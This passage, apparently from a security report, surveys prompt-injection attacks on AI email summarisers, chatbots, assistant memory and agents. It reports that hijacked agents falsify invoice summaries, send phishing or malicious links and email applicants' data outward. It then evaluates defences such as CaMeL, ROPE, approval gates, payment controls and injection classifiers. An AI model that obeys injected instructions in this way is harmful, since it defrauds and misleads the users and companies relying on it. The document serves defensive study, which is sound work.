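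Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher who found the Copilot flaw, told Underhill that the most interesting result was how much more convincing the false alert became inside the summary. "The attacker just needs the assistant to speak with authority," Ahmeti said. His claim is plausible, but Permiso tested Copilot, not its users. Measuring the summary's effect would require showing people the same alert in an email and in a summary.

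### Emails for both the reader and the assistant

By October 2026, attackers were sending emails designed to work on either audience. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had warned about prompt injection more than a year earlier, and the company has now described an email that looked like ordinary internal correspondence. Mascellino reports that the sender and recipient addresses were the same and that the message came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that judge a sender's reputation.

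*Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) describes an email aimed at both the human reader and an AI assistant. It gave the reader a password-protected attachment, which can stop security software from inspecting the file, and included the password in the message. It also had hidden instructions that could make an assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. Arntz points out that someone who had sensibly ignored the email might then see it again as a recommendation from a tool they trust.

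Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false task to the summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details. In the invented accounts-payable company, a clerk might see this in the day's priorities and do it, even though the agent can't change supplier records itself. The change history would show only that the clerk made the change, so the company might never learn why unless it had kept the summary.

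These emails were real, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and it described the effect on assistants only as possible. Arntz adds that the hidden text may never reach the model, because email tools differ in how they extract and prepare messages.

### False summaries, with and without hidden text

Forcepoint has tested what can happen when the text does reach the model. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, gives the details of the company's August 2026 test, in which an unprotected summariser overstated an invoice. The researchers ran a clean email and an injected one through the same model ten times each:

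| What the summary contained | Clean email | Injected email |
|---|---|---|
| The false amount, €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The false meeting date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The name of the real contact | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The real deadline | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

None of the summaries of the injected email mentioned that it contained two versions of the facts. The recipient saw 537 characters of text, while the software sent the model 1,009. A program that compared the two texts would have found the difference, as hireEZ's detectors do with CVs.

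That comparison would not have been enough in Forcepoint's next test. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a September study in which the researchers put a forged second message inside the email, so that it looked like part of a longer conversation. The original message gave an unpaid invoice of €8,650, while the forged one gave €46,200 and a different date.

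*AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026) tested six versions of the email. The forged message was in plain view, below 30 blank lines, or hidden, each with and without an explicit instruction to the AI. The false amount and date appeared in all ten summaries of every version, including the one with the forged message in plain view and no instruction.

The 60 runs are closer to six independent results than to 60, because in both studies the researchers used a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero the model tends to give nearly the same answer each time it receives the same text. The summariser also had no safeguards, and the researchers used only one email program, so the studies do not show how commercial products would perform.

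The version in plain view also barely counts as prompt injection and is closer to the data injection that Zhang and colleagues found in CVs. A person reading the whole email might believe the forged message too, but someone who reads only the summary has no chance to notice signs that something is wrong, such as an odd header or an amount that has suddenly grown.

The $88,000 invoices that Sublime Security found in October came with a fabricated chain of replies written for human readers. A summariser might report that conversation as genuine even if the software had removed every hidden instruction. The recipient's company could check its mail records for the quoted messages, since replies forged in the body of one email never arrived as separate emails.

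### Phishing from a company's own address

A hijacked assistant can also deceive people who have never used it. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes researcher Inti De Ceukelaire's tests of customer-service chatbots that could email customers a copy of the conversation. De Ceukelaire forged an email address so that a chatbot would treat the request as coming from a genuine customer, then typed instructions into the chat. The chatbot wrote what was effectively a phishing email and sent it to someone else from the company's support address.

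This was direct injection, and it also depended on the company's failure to check who was asking. Even a careful check of the sender's address would have shown the recipient nothing wrong, because the email came from the company.

De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties from a few weekends of testing such chatbots. The companies could prevent this attack by sending transcripts only to an address they have already verified. They could also have ordinary code write the email, so the model cannot choose its wording.

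### Recommendation poisoning

Businesses as well as criminals try to influence assistants. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but some sites add an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saves this to memory, the company may get an advantage in later conversations on the same subject.

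Microsoft (2026) calls this AI recommendation poisoning. Over 60 days, its researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in finance, health, law and other industries, and one was a security vendor. All were real businesses, and none was a known scammer. Some requests included complete marketing copy. Free tools and website plugins make the buttons easy to add.

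These requests reach the assistant as if the user had typed them, so its training to rank a user's request above retrieved text helps the company. The user clicked the button to get a summary and probably never agreed to a lasting preference. They could find the hidden part by reading the full request or checking the assistant's saved memories.

Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical finance chief who clicks such a button, asks the assistant about cloud suppliers weeks later, and commits millions to the company it recommends. Microsoft says this "isn't a thought experiment", but its researchers observed attempts to plant preferences, not purchases that resulted from them. Microsoft gives no success rate and notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, behaviour that people had reported in Copilot no longer occurred.

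A company can also put the instruction on its web page and wait for an assistant to read it while comparing products. Khodayari and colleagues found this kind of promotion among the injections on the web, and the false DeBank site used the same method for fraud. The text can influence an answer only if the assistant reads the page for that question, because the method doesn't involve memory.

Ordinary advertising copy may also influence a model, as false experience in a CV does. Before a large purchase, it is safer to ask the assistant for its sources and compare them with sources the supplier does not control.

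### One page, many assistants

An attacker can reach many people by writing one web page. The number of corrupted answers depends on how often assistants read the page and how often they follow its injected instructions. If assistants read a page 50,000 times and complied at the 1.6% rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured, the page would corrupt 800 answers.

An average can hide how unevenly those answers would be spread across users. Suppose 13 models read the same page, and one always follows the injection while the others never do. The injection's average success rate is 7.7%, but everyone who uses that one model gets the corrupted answer. People who read a scam page differ in how suspicious they are, whereas users of the same assistant may all depend on a single model and share its weakness. When the model's maker fixes that weakness, they all benefit.

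The pages are well documented, but their effect on users is not. The models that treated the false DeBank site as legitimate did so in Zscaler's closed test, and Zscaler did not report how many real users, if any, received a false recommendation because of it.

A public injection is also easier to find. A researcher can search an archive for it, and a search engine can remove the page for all its users at once. But only the sender, the recipient and their banks can see the description of a two-cent transfer.

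### One memory entry, many answers

A memory entry usually affects one person, but it can last. If 1,000 people click a poisoned button and their assistants save the entry, there are 1,000 entries to remove. Taking down the button would prevent new entries but wouldn't delete the existing ones. Each one could influence every later question on the same subject, including questions the page never addressed.

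Microsoft observed the links and demonstrated on a fictional website how a click could add the site to an assistant's list of trusted sources. It did not publish how many people clicked the real links or how many assistants saved the entries. Forcepoint has built a working demonstration in which a false memory takes effect later. Researchers still need to measure how much a single entry changes an assistant's recommendations, and for how long, in the products people use.

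A preference that a company plants to promote its own articles could also help a criminal. Microsoft points out that some of the companies' websites have comment sections and forums. An assistant that has learned to trust the whole site may give extra weight to a stranger's comment there.

### Output that becomes new source material

Prompt injection can reach more people in a third way, when one system's output becomes another system's input. Kumar's *PromptSpy* describes a Forcepoint simulation in which one company's AI writes an email and the recipient's AI reads it. Greshake and colleagues warned of this kind of spread in 2023.

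The theft from Grok's wallet is an observed case of a single handover, in which Bankrbot acted on text that Grok had published. For an injection to keep spreading, each corrupted output has to produce more than one new corrupted output on average. Suppose 100 assistants include a false claim in their summaries, five other systems read each summary, and one in ten of those systems repeats the claim. That produces 50 new copies, then 25, and the spread dies out after about 200 copies in total. If one system in four repeated the claim, each round would be larger than the last.

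A false claim may get further through a workflow than the injected instruction that produced it. When a summariser turns an injected email into a short statement that a supplier is owed €46,200, the next model receives an ordinary sentence without the instruction, so a filter has nothing to detect.

In the invented company, an employee might save that summary in the archive that staff search with a chatbot. Someone who later asked about the supplier could get an answer based on the summary, which would look more reliable than an outside email because it is the company's own document. If the chatbot found both the summary and the original email, they might seem to confirm each other even though the summary came from the email. Deleting the email after discovering the attack would leave the summary in place, and the company could find it only if its provenance records linked it to the email.

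## Limiting what a hijacked workflow can do

No filter catches every injection, so an organisation has to decide how much an injected instruction could do if a model followed it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from this assumption in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable protection, and they recommend building agents for particular jobs.

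It makes sense to remove unnecessary permissions before adding approval gates. A team only has to remove a permission once, whereas an approval gate takes somebody's attention every time it is triggered. Approval can then be saved for actions that other controls haven't made safe.

### Remove permissions

Least privilege means giving a system only the permissions its task needs, which often involves replacing a broad tool with a narrow one. The invented accounts-payable company could replace its agent's unrestricted email tool with one that accepts only an invoice number and one of five standard questions, and sends the question to the address in the supplier's record. Cline's sorting agent needed to label bug reports, but not to run commands.

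The software that carries out the tool calls has to enforce the limits, because an injection may override a system prompt that forbids the model to use a tool. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests limits of this kind by assuming that the attacker already controls the model. The researchers inserted the malicious tool calls themselves, in 609 combinations of task and attack, so a model that resisted the injection could not make weak limits look strong. They report that the limits lowered performance by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

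Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that can only find files and move them. An injected instruction could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

### Separate reading from acting

If the workflow needs a powerful tool, the team can keep that tool away from the model that reads untrusted content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, four of which work mainly by separation.

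The simplest design is the action selector. The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions, such as showing a customer their last order. It never sees the result, so text in the result cannot influence it.

In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model call handles each document. Suppose an agent must find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads the whole folder, an instruction in one file could make it send the others to an attacker. With map-reduce, each call can return only yes or no for its file, and a later step collects the files marked yes. A malicious file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the system treats the others.

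For tasks that need more than a yes or no, Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, ordinary software stores the address under a label. The privileged model can then address a message to that label, and the software fills in the actual address only when it makes the tool call. The address may still be the attacker's, but the attacker's text never reaches the privileged model.

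Context minimisation deals with injections in the user's own request. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to give a large discount. The system can turn the request into a database search and then delete the customer's wording before a model writes the answer.

### Fix the plan before the model reads anything

The other two patterns fix the sequence of actions in advance. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, a plan-then-execute agent commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change the email's content.

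Code-then-execute replaces the list of steps with a computer program. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It works in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs to interpret untrusted text, it passes the text to a quarantined model and stores the answer, which the planning model never sees.
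4. The software tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether the organisation's policies allow that value to be used there.

This design is the closest equivalent so far to the parameterised query that protects databases, except that the software around the model keeps instructions separate from data. Untrusted text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new action. If the program pays approved invoices and raises queries about doubtful ones, an injection might get a doubtful invoice paid.

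In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injections in the material agents read. They divided the tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it.

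On a second benchmark, of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These runs had no policies for step 4, so the drop came from fixing the plan and separating the models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with policy checks switched on, CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 AgentDojo tasks with either of the two models tested.

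*SecureClaw* (2026) also shows that a secure system may not be very useful. None of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The researchers' own system completed 59, though they had an interest in the result and had to adapt CaMeL for the comparison. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task.

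CaMeL's guarantee about the plan does not depend on whether a model recognises an attack, so it may be worth its drawbacks even with strong models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 followed none of the benchmark's 949 injections and Fable 5 followed 1.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues still warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the target, and adaptive attackers have beaten every leading model tested in a large study.

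The guarantee can fail when agents pass work to one another. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, a user asked a group of agents, all running CaMeL, to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent fetched database records that contained an injection, and a coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the injected instruction, and the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The handover from Grok to Bankrbot failed in a similar way.

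Peters-Gill and colleagues address this problem by dividing each request into instructions and data, with software that keeps tool output out of the instructions. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded, and task completion on the second benchmark fell by only another 3.2 points.

### Restrict where values come from and where data can go

Fixed plans work well for predictable tasks but poorly for requests such as "do what John's email asks", because nobody can write the plan without reading the email. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark that requires agents to revise their plans as they work.

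ROPE lets the agent plan freely and checks the important details of each action instead. Before deployment, the team lists every tool that can change something or send data out, along with the details that could cause harm, such as a payment's recipient. Each detail gets a default rule about where its value may come from. The system then handles a task as follows:

1. A model reads the user's request, the list of rules and trusted facts about the user's account, and adjusts the rules to fit the task. It never sees untrusted content.
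2. As the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of everything it reads. A value may be trusted if it appears in the user's request, in content from an authenticated sender the user named, or in protected fields of the user's own records.
3. Before a listed action runs, the software checks that each guarded value appears in a source its rule accepts. If one doesn't, the software blocks the action.

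No model takes part in the final check, so an attacker cannot get a value accepted by rewording the injection. Across four models on AgentDyn, Ma and colleagues measured attack success rates of 0.2% to 0.3% with ROPE, which retained up to 84% of the tasks that unprotected agents completed. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, ROPE lowered the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3% but also lowered the task completion rate from 46.7% to 36.7%.

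The guarantee holds only if the list is complete, the records are protected and the sender information is true. A criminal who has broken into a supplier's email account passes the sender check. When Ma and colleagues replaced the model in step 1 with a cheaper one, the attack success rate rose to as much as 5.8%. Forbidding the model to loosen any default rule reduced the rate to zero, but the agent then completed at most 18.3% of tasks.

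One failed task is especially relevant to accounts payable. A user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it. ROPE blocked the payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which ROPE treats as untrusted. The bill was genuine, but the software could not distinguish its account number from an attacker's. To pay such a bill safely, the system needs the account number from a trusted source other than the bill.

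Restricting where data can go also limits what a hijacked workflow can do. A CaMeL policy can stop private data from reaching anyone without permission to read it. Simpler systems can limit email to addresses on record, block connections to unlisted sites, and remove outside links and images from what the model writes.

Limits on email should also cover messages to coworkers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that treating internal email as safe may prevent leaks but still allows an injection to trigger a message asking a coworker to approve something dangerous. The $88,000 invoices of October 2026 relied on an internal forward of this kind.

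A hijacked agent can send harmful content to the correct recipient. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to send an article summary to a colleague named Alice. The article contained an injection, and the agent also sent Alice a malicious link. ROPE allowed this because the user had chosen the recipient and there was no fixed source to check the message's wording against. Of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE across two benchmarks, 21 put harmful content into a message to a legitimate recipient.

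### When the injection corrupts a judgement

Another 23 of those 51 attacks needed no tool call. The agent recommended the hotel that the injection promoted. Ma and colleagues say ROPE is not meant to prevent misleading replies, and no defence that checks only actions can prevent them.

The same limit applies to the CV screener, the advertisement reviewer and the refund agent. A fixed plan might be "score this CV and invite the candidate if the score is above 80". If an injection raises the score to 95, the software still follows the plan but invites the wrong person.

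Assessing each CV in a separate call can still limit the damage, because an injection can then raise its author's score but cannot lower anyone else's. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that a candidate could also improve their ranking with a particularly good-looking CV. That comparison holds for persuasive wording, but a hidden instruction may earn a high score for a candidate with no relevant experience.

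It helps to ask the model for checkable facts instead of a verdict. A model can extract how many years a candidate worked for each employer, and ordinary code can apply the job's requirements. The candidate can still lie, but a recruiter can check a claim of ten years against references, which isn't possible with a score of 95.

Some judgements, such as whether a research paper is original, can't be reduced to a set of factual fields. If such a decision matters and the author could gain from corrupting it, a person has to read the work.

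### Put approval gates on what cannot be undone

An approval gate holds an action until a person or a fixed rule allows it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate in which fixed rules first block forbidden actions, further rules allow low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. The team running the workflow sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be reversed. Moving an email to another folder can go ahead, while a large payment to a new account should wait for approval.

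Sorting is necessary because people stop reading permission requests when they get too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. The company's experiment with paid developers is stronger evidence, since most of them approved a dangerous command. The developers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, although they were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose.

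Other research supports the pattern. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, actions ran under automatic approval, which some users preferred to answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

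Letting people write their own permission rules may not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested policies in which users could tell an agent to allow an action, refuse it or ask first. Under these policies, agents still took 148 actions that exceeded the task, and users had personally approved 133 of them. Choosing "ask" only postponed the decision, and users tended to say yes when the agent asked.

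Even an attentive person may lack the information to decide whether to approve an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain that information. A payment proposal can show the right supplier and a plausible amount without showing that somebody changed the supplier's bank account yesterday. The approval screen should therefore show the original document, any differences from the company's records, and who changed those records. It should not rely on the agent's stated reason.

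Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions may also help. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans, but not that they would spot an attack, since many probably reject a plan because they want the work done differently.

A sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can act without affecting anything outside, also reduces the number of permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer permission prompts, but notes that this is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the usual alternative in commercial products is to have another model review the agent's actions, often with little user control over its decisions.

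### Controls on payments

Finance departments already have controls that do not depend on a model. A spending cap is the simplest, but it needs to cover totals as well as single payments. With a cap of €5,000 per payment and no daily limit, a hijacked agent could make 20 payments of €4,900 and send out €98,000 in total. A cap also does little against small thefts, such as the $3 licence fee.

A list of approved payees is stronger if the agent cannot edit it. Criminals then have an incentive to change an existing entry. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) reports $55.5 billion in exposed losses from this kind of email fraud between October 2013 and December 2023. It advises companies to verify changes to account information through a second channel. Nacha (2024), which sets the rules for direct bank payments in the United States, recommends calling the requester on a known phone number.

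The phone number used to confirm a change of bank details should come from a record that predates the request. Wells Fargo's *Understand business email compromise fraud* describes an accounts-payable employee who called to confirm a supplier's new bank account but used the number in the email that requested the change. A $620,000 payment followed. An agent that looks up the number in the latest correspondence would repeat this mistake.

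Banks can check the payee too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) has required banks in the euro area to compare a payee's name with the account number since 9 October 2025. The bank tells the payer whether the two match, nearly match or do not match, or that it could not check, according to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025). The check would probably have exposed the invoice that named a company but directed the money to an individual's account.

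The check protects a company only if the company takes the name from its own supplier record. If both the name and the account number come from a false invoice, they may match perfectly. PwC Legal notes that payers who are not consumers can waive the check, so a company that pays in bulk should find out whether it has. Checking payees separately in advance leaves a gap because an earlier check cannot be directly linked to a later payment order, according to the Euro Banking Association's *Implementing VOP for bulks*.

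### Signed mandates for shopping agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for purchases that agents make on a user's behalf. It records what the user has authorised in digitally signed mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates the checkout mandate, which covers the goods, from the payment mandate, which covers the money, and ties both to the same order. If someone changes the order after signing, verification fails.

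When the user is present, they see the finished order on an approval screen and authorise it. This screen must not depend on a language model, so an injected instruction cannot rewrite its explanation of the charges. When the user is absent, the process has four steps:

1. The user approves limits in advance, such as a budget and permitted payment methods, and these go into an open mandate.
2. The agent finds a product, and the shop signs the resulting order.
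3. The agent signs a closed mandate for that particular order.
4. The shop and the payment provider use ordinary code to check the signatures and confirm that the purchase is within the user's limits.

The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. This shortens the time a hijacked agent has to use one.

A valid mandate still doesn't prove that the user wanted the purchase. In Unit 42's gift card scenario, an open mandate that recorded only a $1,000 budget would not stop the agent from adding the $100 card to a $900 television, because the signatures would be valid and the total would be within budget. To block the card, the mandate would also have to restrict which goods the agent could buy.

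*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) found the same general weakness in version 0.2 of the protocol. Mandates protect an order after signing, but not the product descriptions, tool results and messages that shaped it. The researchers catalogued 48 threats and rated eight high. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment was available, so the results show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

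### The accounts-payable workflow, redesigned

In an ordinary company, a purchase order can do much of what an open mandate does for a shopper, because it predates the invoice. The invented company can use this to rebuild its workflow:

1. A model without tools sorts each message into one of four categories.
2. A separate model call reads each invoice and fills in fixed fields for the supplier, invoice number, order number, amount and account number. Code rejects any field in the wrong format, and no free text goes further.
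3. Code finds the purchase order, compares the amount, checks that the goods arrived and looks for duplicates. It takes the account to be paid from the supplier record. The number on the invoice serves only as a comparison.
4. If everything matches, code prepares the payment within daily and individual caps. If anything differs, it holds the invoice.
5. A person examines each held invoice next to the company's own records, and decides whether to release it.

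No model can send email or edit supplier records. Code sends standard questions to the address on record. If a supplier asks to change its bank account, an employee calls the number the company already had, and a second employee approves the change.

The redesign also solves ROPE's problem with the electricity bill, because the payment never depends on an account number that appears only in the invoice.

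| Attempted fraud | What the new workflow does | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice with a criminal's account number | Holds the invoice because the account differs from the record | The reviewer accepts the new account without calling |
| An inflated amount | Compares it with the order | A small overcharge passes if the company tolerates small differences |
| A false $88,000 invoice forwarded by an assistant | Finds no purchase order and holds it | The reviewer believes the forged conversation |
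| An instruction to email order details to an outsider | Gives no model a way to send email | An employee sends the details by hand |
| A false request to change bank details | Requires a call to a known number | The criminal also controls the supplier's phone |
| A bill from a real supplier for work it never did | Checks for a record of receipt | An employee wrongly confirmed the work |

An injection can still corrupt the extracted fields. It might replace an invoice's order number with that of a genuine open order, but the money would then go to the supplier on that order, so a stranger would gain nothing. A dishonest supplier could use this to get paid early on one of its own orders, which is why step 3 also checks that the goods arrived. An injection could also make the model misclassify a real invoice as a question, which would delay payment without stealing anything.

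New suppliers remain a weak point because the company has no trusted record of them. Someone has to verify their identity and bank account before the first payment. Purchases made without a purchase order, such as small subscriptions, also need a person's approval or a tightly capped budget.

The company gives up some automation, because a person now has to search earlier correspondence to explain a mismatch, which the old agent could do. If 6,000 of the 10,000 monthly messages are invoices and 5% fail a check, the reviewer would see 300 held invoices a month, or about 15 each working day, instead of approving about 300 proposals a day. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 50 hours a month.

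An attacker who cannot get past the code may try to wear out the reviewer by sending hundreds of invoices that fail the checks, including the one the attacker wants approved. The company can limit how many held invoices from one sender reach the reviewer, but an attacker can use many addresses. It is safer to have code reject any invoice that comes from an unknown sender and lacks a valid order number, and to avoid giving the reviewer a daily quota.

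## Screening incoming content and training models to resist it

The redesigned accounts-payable workflow limits what a stranger can gain even if every model in it follows injected instructions. Such limits do much less for a CV screener or an email summariser, because the attacker wants to change the model's answer. These systems depend more on keeping injected text away from the model and on using a model that ignores any that gets through.

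Before content reaches the model, an organisation can use software to remove text that a person could not see, label the rest by source, and run a classifier that looks for embedded instructions. The model provides further protection if its maker has trained it to rank instructions by where they come from.

### Removing hidden text

Before an email or document reaches the model, software can delete anything a reader would not see on screen. This would remove the hidden lines in CVs and the forwarding instruction in the $88,000 invoice emails. It works however the hidden text is worded, because the software checks only whether text is visible.

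The check takes little compute. But legitimate documents also contain hidden text, such as picture descriptions for blind readers or the preview line of a newsletter, so deleting all of it will sometimes remove something useful.

The software has to remove the hidden words as well as the formatting around them. If it removes only the formatting, the model still receives the words but loses the signs that they were hidden, as in Khodayari and colleagues' plain-text trials. The company should also keep the original file, since a large difference between the visible text and the full text is evidence of an attack.

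This layer does nothing about visible text, such as the forged message in Forcepoint's second test. It can also miss hidden text if the software interprets a file differently from the program that displays it to the reader.

### Labelling untrusted content

Developers can mark retrieved material as data, put it in a separate type of message, or add a reminder to ignore any instructions in it. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking data sections made injection harder, and notes that even simple tags around outside content can help. Labels add only a few tokens, and because they don't block anything, they cause no false alarms.

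In *SecPO*, a paper on training models to resist injection, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) put untrusted data in a dedicated message type. They assume the surrounding software is written well enough that text in a data message cannot turn that message into a real user message. An attacker can still write text that resembles a user's message. This sometimes works, perhaps because style can outweigh a label, as Ye and colleagues found.

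A label is also only as accurate as the information used to assign it. Chen and colleagues leave out cases where the system doesn't know which content to trust, which are common in an office. If the controller's assistant had forwarded the $88,000 invoice, a system that labels mail by its latest sender would have marked it as internal. As with stored text, the label should be based on the least trusted contributor, which requires provenance records.

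### Classifiers that look for instructions

An injection classifier is usually a small model that reads each incoming item and scores how likely it is to contain an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the software drops or holds the item. Classifiers are popular because a team can add one without changing the agent or its model.

Classifiers improve on lists of forbidden phrases, which David C warns against because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. But a classifier learns from examples and may not recognise an injection in material unlike those examples.

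Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 classifiers on the output of tools in two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench (customer service for a shop and an airline). Liu ran the correct tool calls without any model, so the output was certain to be harmless, and then ran them again with injections planted in the data. A third test used BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code. The table gives results for five of the classifiers, with each threshold set so that the classifier flagged 1% of the harmless items in that test.

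| Classifier | Caught in AgentDojo | Caught in τ-bench | Caught in BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA scores would choose PIGuard, but PIGuard missed nearly every injection in AgentDojo. Its published training data includes 1,116 items from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs's training data included none of the three benchmarks, but its makers had trained it on documents and tool output with planted instructions, the kind of material an agent reads.

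PIGuard's training data also included most of the attack texts used in τ-bench, but as short, separate prompts. This did not help it detect them inside tool output, where it caught 52.1% of the texts it had trained on and 55.8% of the rest.

Most of the classifiers also missed injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task. The best classifier other than PIGuard caught 39% of these in BIPIA. Published filters have often failed against attackers who adapt to them, so Liu treats all these catch rates as upper limits.

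OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a more basic reason why classifiers miss attacks. The most effective real attacks now resemble the deception fraudsters use on people, so spotting one can be as hard as spotting a lie, and the classifier often lacks the context it needs. For example, an email asking for an employee's details may be routine or malicious depending on who sent it and why.

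### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose the invented accounts-payable company screens all 10,000 of its monthly messages, five of which contain injections. Its classifier catches 90% of injections and flags 1% of harmless messages. These figures are illustrative, and few of the classifiers in Liu's test did this well.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with an injection | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
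| Harmless messages | about 100 | about 9,895 | 9,995 |
| All messages | about 104 | about 9,896 | 10,000 |

Only 4.5 of roughly 104 alerts are real, or about 4%. This share is called precision. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula:

precision = (attack share × catch rate) ÷ (attack share × catch rate + harmless share × false-alarm rate)

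If the classifier caught all five injections, precision would rise only to about 5%. If it instead flagged 0.1% of harmless messages rather than 1%, false alarms would fall to about ten a month and precision would rise to 31%.

Precision also changes with the number of attacks. If a criminal campaign sent the company 200 injected messages in a month, the same classifier would raise 180 true alerts and 98 false ones, so nearly two thirds of its alerts would be correct.

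Published tests tend to have attack rates similar to that of the month with the campaign, or higher. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations of systems that look for signs of hijacking in an agent's recorded actions. In the test sets that mixed attacks with normal activity, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. At an assumed attack rate of 2%, one of their own detectors would raise 12.2 false alerts for each true one, even though it scored fairly well on a standard measure of accuracy.

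Injection classifiers can also produce mostly false alerts when injections are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated that 89.3% of one classifier's alerts would be correct if one in ten inputs were an injection, but only 7% if one in 1,000 were.

False alarms are also more common on some subjects than others. The same classifier flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects, taken from public collections. Shire and Kim retrained it with 419 extra harmless examples they had prepared. False alarms on similar prepared examples fell from 48% to 0.1%, but those on the public prompts fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. A filter with an average false-alarm rate of 1% could therefore still flag every invoice from a company's cybersecurity supplier.

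Classifiers can flag even very plain text as an injection. In one of Liu's tests, PIGuard gave the highest possible injection score to a tool's message confirming that it had updated a password. At their default settings, the 15 classifiers flagged from none to over 90% of harmless tool output.

Some false alarms are easy to prevent. Stripping formatting code from software documentation cut PIGuard's false alarms on it from 24.6% to 5.6%. Another classifier, Sheltron, accepts a label for the type of source, and labeling the text as tool output cut its false alarms on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. But when Liu held false alarms at 1%, these changes did not make a poor classifier good at catching injections.

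### Blocking or sending to review

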